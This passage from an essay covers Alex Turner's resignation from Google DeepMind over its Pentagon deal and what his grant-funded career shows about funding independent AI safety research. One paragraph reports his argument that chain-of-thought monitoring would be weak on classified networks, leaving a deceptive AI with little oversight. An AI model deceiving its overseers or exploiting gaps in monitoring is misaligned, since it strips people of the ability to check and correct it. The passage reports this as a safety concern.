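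In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published on 15 July 2026, Turner describes his attempt to keep Google from agreeing. He wrote a 25-page proposal that would have ruled out untargeted profiling of people and autonomous targeting without human control, while allowing uses such as missile defence. A review body would have advised on contracts, and Google would have had to tell its AI staff each year about any cases in which it overrode that advice. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, referred the proposal to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner a verdict.

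News of Google's classified deal came out on 27 April. Turner objected that the deal's wording on ethical limits was not binding, and Fortune (2026) quoted a post in which he wrote that Google "affirms it can't veto usage". OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, according to Fortune, and Anthropic had refused.

According to Turner, Google says its AI principles have not changed. Hassabis argued that the company considers whether benefits substantially outweigh harms, and that it needs to work with democratic governments. Managers also assured staff that the military would get access only through an API, a standard interface for sending requests to a model. Turner replied that Google had removed explicit bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles in 2025, and that it can't weigh harms it never hears about. The second objection is strong if, as he believes,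 the military runs Gemini on isolated servers. He acknowledged that Google had stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. He also acknowledged that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal, but he thought Google could then have walked away.

Turner left on 9 June 2026, according to his shorter account, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. He had wondered since February whether he could do better safety work elsewhere, and thinks he would have stayed a few more months if not for the deal.

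### Since leaving

Turner did not join another AI company, and he turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. In July he described himself as unemployed and as an independent alignment researcher. Other staff have left over Google's military work. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October, as Biddle reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026).

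In his July essay, Turner also argued against the deal on safety grounds. He expects that DeepMind's safety case for an advanced model would rely heavily on trained people reading its chain of thought. Google's staff can't do this on a classified network, and the military may have nobody trained to do it. A deceptive AI would then have weak oversight and access to powerful decision-makers. Turner hopes the military will train its own monitors.

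He has since proposed slowing the largest training runs at the leading companies to give safety researchers more time. He was speaking at a summit held by the Indian broadcaster NDTV on 23 October 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). Under his proposal, smaller labs and businesses could continue work such as an Indian start-up's farming assistant.

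At the same event Turner put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three. He described this as an intuitive judgement, not the output of a model. The figure is lower than the 70% in his dissertation, but that estimate covered fifty years, so the change doesn't mean he has become less worried.

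## How is the case cited, and what can one career show about grant-funded research?

Few people have publicly cited Turner as evidence for paying researchers directly, and those who did had a stake in the matter. In May 2021, a donor who usually gave to MIRI asked where small donations would do most to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, replied under *What is the most effective way to donate to AGI XRisk mitigation?* (2021) that the best choice was probably an organisation that funds independent researchers, "notably the LTFF".

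Shimi wrote that such grants had a good track record of producing valuable research, and that they let people start careers and explore subjects that few others reward. He added that they cost less than a new hire at MIRI, CHAI or the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's new organisation. As evidence of the track record, he first named John Wentworth and Steve Byrnes, then listed Turner among several others the LTFF had helped. He noted that Byrnes's money actually came from a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and the winner decides where it goes.

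Shimi disclosed that the Long-Term Future Fund had funded him too, and said he would hold the same view even if he never received another dollar. According to the fund, his grant was $60,000 for a year of independent research. He deserves credit for disclosing the funding, but someone living on this kind of grant probably knows more of its successes than its failures. He wrote more than two years before DeepMind hired Turner, so his praise was based on Turner's research into impact measures and power-seeking.

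The other citations come from the grantmakers. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund seeks donations on its home page, *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI*, where it lists Turner's 2023 stipend among six example grants. The same team had made these grants for the LTFF, and it says it is proud to have funded many of the recipients early in their careers. It did fund Turner early in his career, but the 2023 stipend was at least his fifth grant. The page also lists him at Oregon State University, which he had left the year before. The fund's separate page about the stipend gives the outcome as one paper so far, without naming it.

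Habryka gave the strongest endorsement when he ranked the grants to Turner among the LTFF's best, but he had recommended them himself. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund from 2021 to 2023, named seven public grantees that stood out to her, and Turner was not one of them. She offered the list only as a sample, so his absence doesn't mean she thought poorly of his work, but it does suggest that not everyone saw him as an obvious example of a standout grantee.

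### From one career to a case for grants

None of these people set out a full argument, and Shimi called his own comment a "quick thought". But for Turner's career to give a donor a reason to fund other researchers, four things have to be true:

1. The grants caused the work, or a good part of it.
2. The work was valuable.
3. Turner was an independent researcher.
4. Other people who get such grants can expect similar results.

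The first claim is doubtful if it means that the grants started Turner's career, since AUP came before them. Some of the fund's managers made the more modest case that a small grant gives a promising person time when they have little of it.

In a public Q&A, *Long-Term Future Fund* (2020), Adam Gleave said he wanted more applications that would buy extra time for people already doing great work. His rule was that if he would happily pay someone $Y a year to do the work independently, and their employer pays them $X, he should be happy to add the difference, provided they have a good plan for the money. For example, if a student's research seems worth $70,000 a year and the university pays $30,000, the fund could add up to $40,000.

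This is a sensible way to avoid underpaying people, but it doesn't measure what the grant changes. The student in the example would have done much of the $70,000 worth of research anyway. The extra $40,000 is well spent only if it buys enough additional research, perhaps by letting the student give up a teaching job, or keeps the student from leaving. Turner's 2019 grant plausibly freed time for more research, but nobody has published an estimate of how many hours.

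The rejected applicants might have shown what happens without a grant. In 2020 the LTFF received 211 applications and funded 34, according to Bergal. In the *Long-Term Future Fund* session, one manager said they knew of no rejected proposal that had turned out to be really good, but admitted that they had not checked systematically and would only know about projects someone else had funded. The remark is therefore very weak evidence that the fund's money was decisive.

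### Whether the work was valuable

Shimi recommended research that Turner himself turned against a year later. The grants could still have been worthwhile, because research can be worth funding even if its main result is that an approach doesn't work.

In 2023, Habryka wrote in the report by Bergal and colleagues that the theorems seemed worth having, but that he deeply regretted their "overly academic/formal presentation", which he said had led people to read too much into them. He had often seen this in academic work meant partly to make a field look legitimate. He was keener on steering vectors, which he considered an obvious thing to try that might help, and he wanted to see far more work of that kind.

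A funder could also count Turner's later steering work, mentoring and DeepMind projects in favour of the early grants. In the 2020 session, Bergal said that paying a smart person to test their fit for AI safety was a very good use of money, because if they turn out to be good, the fund has "in some sense" paid for a lifetime of research. But Turner was already committed to alignment in 2019, so a funder can't credit the grants with a lifetime of research he was likely to do anyway. DeepMind's decision to hire him is also better evidence that he was a capable researcher than that his research made AI safer.

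### How independent he was

For most of the period Shimi was praising, Turner had a university post, an adviser and summers at CHAI. One participant in the 2020 session argued that someone who works on AI safety in an ordinary doctoral programme, where nobody else does, is still "sorta an independent researcher". This fairly describes Turner's choice of subject.

But the case for funding people outside institutions depends on more than who picks the topic. The LTFF's managers gave several reasons for doing it:

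- Employers are rightly cautious, because firing people is hard on everyone, so they often pass over candidates who might be either excellent or poor. A grant gives such a person time to build up work to show.
- Gleave thought most safety organisations could grow by only 10% to 30% a year while still mentoring new people properly. Grants could support good researchers until there were enough posts.
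- Some managers worried that universities and companies reward the wrong things, and thought people might do better work away from them.

Turner's career is a poor test of the third reason because, if Habryka is right about the theorems, Turner was responding to academic incentives while the LTFF was paying him. His career fits the second reason better, since he moved from a doctorate to a fellowship to a company, although CHAI had room for him all along.

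Gleave was wary of long-term independent research and valued the structure and mentoring that organisations offer. He said he would become more enthusiastic if independent researchers formed flourishing communities of their own. Turner's career is not evidence against Gleave's view, because Turner had plenty of colleagues.

Another argument for supporting people outside the AI companies is that employees and prospective employees may hesitate to criticise these companies. Turner's career doesn't settle this. He made his most prominent criticism of an AI company while working for it, and then resigned.

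### What a cheap grant leaves out

The university's contribution also complicates Shimi's point about cost. By May 2021 the LTFF had awarded Turner about $90,000 over two years, which is surely less than a research organisation would have spent to employ him. But the fund paid only part of the cost of his research, because Oregon State and other funders also contributed.

The LTFF set out to pay $220,000 for a year of Turner's full-time work. Habryka explained in the report by Bergal and colleagues that he usually started from what a person could earn in industry and subtracted 30%. He also thought self-employed people should get 20% to 40% more than employees, to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. Under both rules, someone who could earn $200,000 in industry would get between $168,000 and $196,000. A nonprofit that pays modest salaries could hire a researcher for less.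 Grants are therefore cheap mainly when someone else already covers most of the researcher's costs, as was the case for Turner before 2022.

### What happened to the other grants

Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) is the best public evidence on whether others can expect similar results. It reviews the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, the second of which included Turner's first grant. At least two years had passed by then, enough time for grantees to produce something.

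| Outcome | Grants | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. Those 11 grants received about 40% of the money and made up 65% of the 17 grants Sempere could judge.

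Sempere designed the review to be quick, aiming for "80% of value in 20% of the time". He searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee and consulted few other people. Some grantees had almost no presence online. When he followed up on a few of these, he found that some had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so a lack of information doesn't always mean failure. He also left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. The success rate would be 11 in 28 (39%) if all the unknown and excluded grants failed, and 22 in 28 (79%) if they all succeeded.

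Sempere shared his full ratings with some of the fund's managers but published only two examples, neither of them Turner's grant, because he thought public ratings could hurt people who had taken reasonable risks. The public therefore can't tell which row of the table includes Turner's grant, or whether it was among the five exclusions.

The ratings are also relative to expectations. A modest project that did what it promised counts as a success, as does one that changed the field. The 48% therefore doesn't measure a new applicant's chance of having a career like Turner's, which must be a good deal lower than the chance of meeting expectations. The rounds were also unusual. Jonas Vollmer, who ran EA Funds, said in the *Long-Term Future Fund* session that he thought some of the April 2019 grants had not been good, and that the fund had since improved its process.

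Sempere observed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seem to have been significantly more successful. He suggested that people may often pursue a direction unpaid, show that they can do it, and get paid later. Turner did this with AUP. If that is the usual pattern, his success is better evidence that the fund can recognise a promising researcher than that it can produce one.

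The fund did little to measure outcomes in those years. Grantees had to report how they spent the money, and the managers looked closely at past work when someone applied for a renewal. Otherwise the managers reviewed past grants informally, mostly those that had been controversial or seemed especially good or bad. They scored each proposal from −5 to +5 but did not routinely forecast results. They said many grants were too small to justify a detailed evaluation.

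Later figures are mostly counts of grants and dollars. Bergal and colleagues disclosed that the LTFF paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, and that 52 grantees asked the fund not to report on them publicly. An outsider repeating Sempere's exercise would have trouble finding those. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), which introduced the LTFF's successor, gives a total of more than 820 grants and just under $35 million since 2017, but no success rate. It says the new fund expects most of its own early-stage grants to return little or nothing and an occasional "home run" to make up for the rest.

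That is compatible with Sempere's 48%, though it sounds much gloomier, because a grant can do everything its recipient promised and still make almost no difference to the long-term future.

### Why one chosen success proves so little

Someone who wants to advertise a fund can look through all its grants and pick the best one. To see how much this matters, suppose a fund makes 20 grants, each with the same chance p of success, and that the results are independent. The chance of at least one success is:

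1 − (1 − p)²⁰

| Chance that each grant succeeds | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1 | 64% |
| 10% | 2 | 88% |
| 20% | 4 | 99% |
| 50% | 10 | Over 99.9% |

So a fund that fails 19 times out of 20 will still usually have a success to show. Suppose a donor thinks the true success rate is equally likely to be 5% or 50%. If the fund shows the donor one success of its own choosing, the donor should now put the chance of the higher rate at about 61%, because 1/(1 + 0.64) is 0.61. If the donor had instead picked a grant at random and found that it had succeeded, the figure would be 91%, or 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05). The figures differ only because of how the donor learned of the success, which could be the same grant in both cases.

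The more grants a fund has made, the less a donor learns from the example it chooses. Among 820 independent grants, a success rate of one in 200 would give a 98% chance of at least one success. Real grants aren't fully independent, since the same few managers chose many of them and a mistaken view about what research matters could make a whole group fail. This changes the exact numbers, but a fund with hundreds of grants can still choose its examples. Counting each of Turner's grants as a separate success doesn't help either, because the fund kept paying him partly because of his earlier work.

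Critics can make the same mistake by judging a fund on one failure. *Review of past grants* criticizes the LTFF over a single $100,000 grant for a video game, arguing that it had no concrete results and that the money could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives. Even if that is right about the grant, a fund that succeeds half the time will still have about ten failures in every 20 grants for critics to choose from.

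Defenders of the fund can reasonably answer that the success rate may be the wrong measure. If a few grants produce most of the value, one big success can justify many failures. Twenty grants of $30,000 cost $600,000, so if 19 achieve nothing, the set still breaks even when the other is worth $600,000. Research that changes how people make AI safe could easily be worth that much.

But this defence makes the first two steps of the argument matter much more. Suppose the successful researcher would have done 90% of the work without the grant. The fund then gets credit for only a tenth of the work's value, so the work has to be worth $6 million for the set to break even. Turner's early research could be worth that much, or very little. The value of funding it depends on how useful the theorems turn out to be and how much he would have done without the money, and neither is known well enough to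 quantify.

### Whether the same path is still open

Even a good record would be a limited guide for someone applying now, because the LTFF closed in August 2026. Caleb Parikh, who led it, wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. He thought a new team using the old name would start with a reputation it had not earned. Turner's grants fit this view well, since one manager repeatedly recommended them while doubting the research. Giving What We Can, which advises people on where to donate, takes the same view in *Effective Altruism Funds*. It evaluated the LTFF in 2023 and chose to rely on the fund, but it doesn't extend that conclusion to the successor, which it will probably review in early 2027.

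The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, still takes applications from individuals at any time and expects most of its grants to be under $150,000. But its managers think the field now lacks organisations more than ways to find and train people, so they put much of their emphasis on starting new organisations. They argue that whether a pilot project runs often depends on getting a first $25,000. If so, a grant of that size could make more difference than Turner's first grant did, since he would have kept doing research without it.

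Far more money is also available from other sources. When the LTFF started in 2017, few other funders made grants in AI safety, but Parikh wrote that several now run large programmes for technical research and career changes. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* announced about £5.6 million for The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that typically gives projects £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI argues that the field needs outside research that doesn't just follow the companies' own approaches. A student in Turner's 2019 position could apply to more funders today, but some of the money would come from the companies whose work they might need to criticise.
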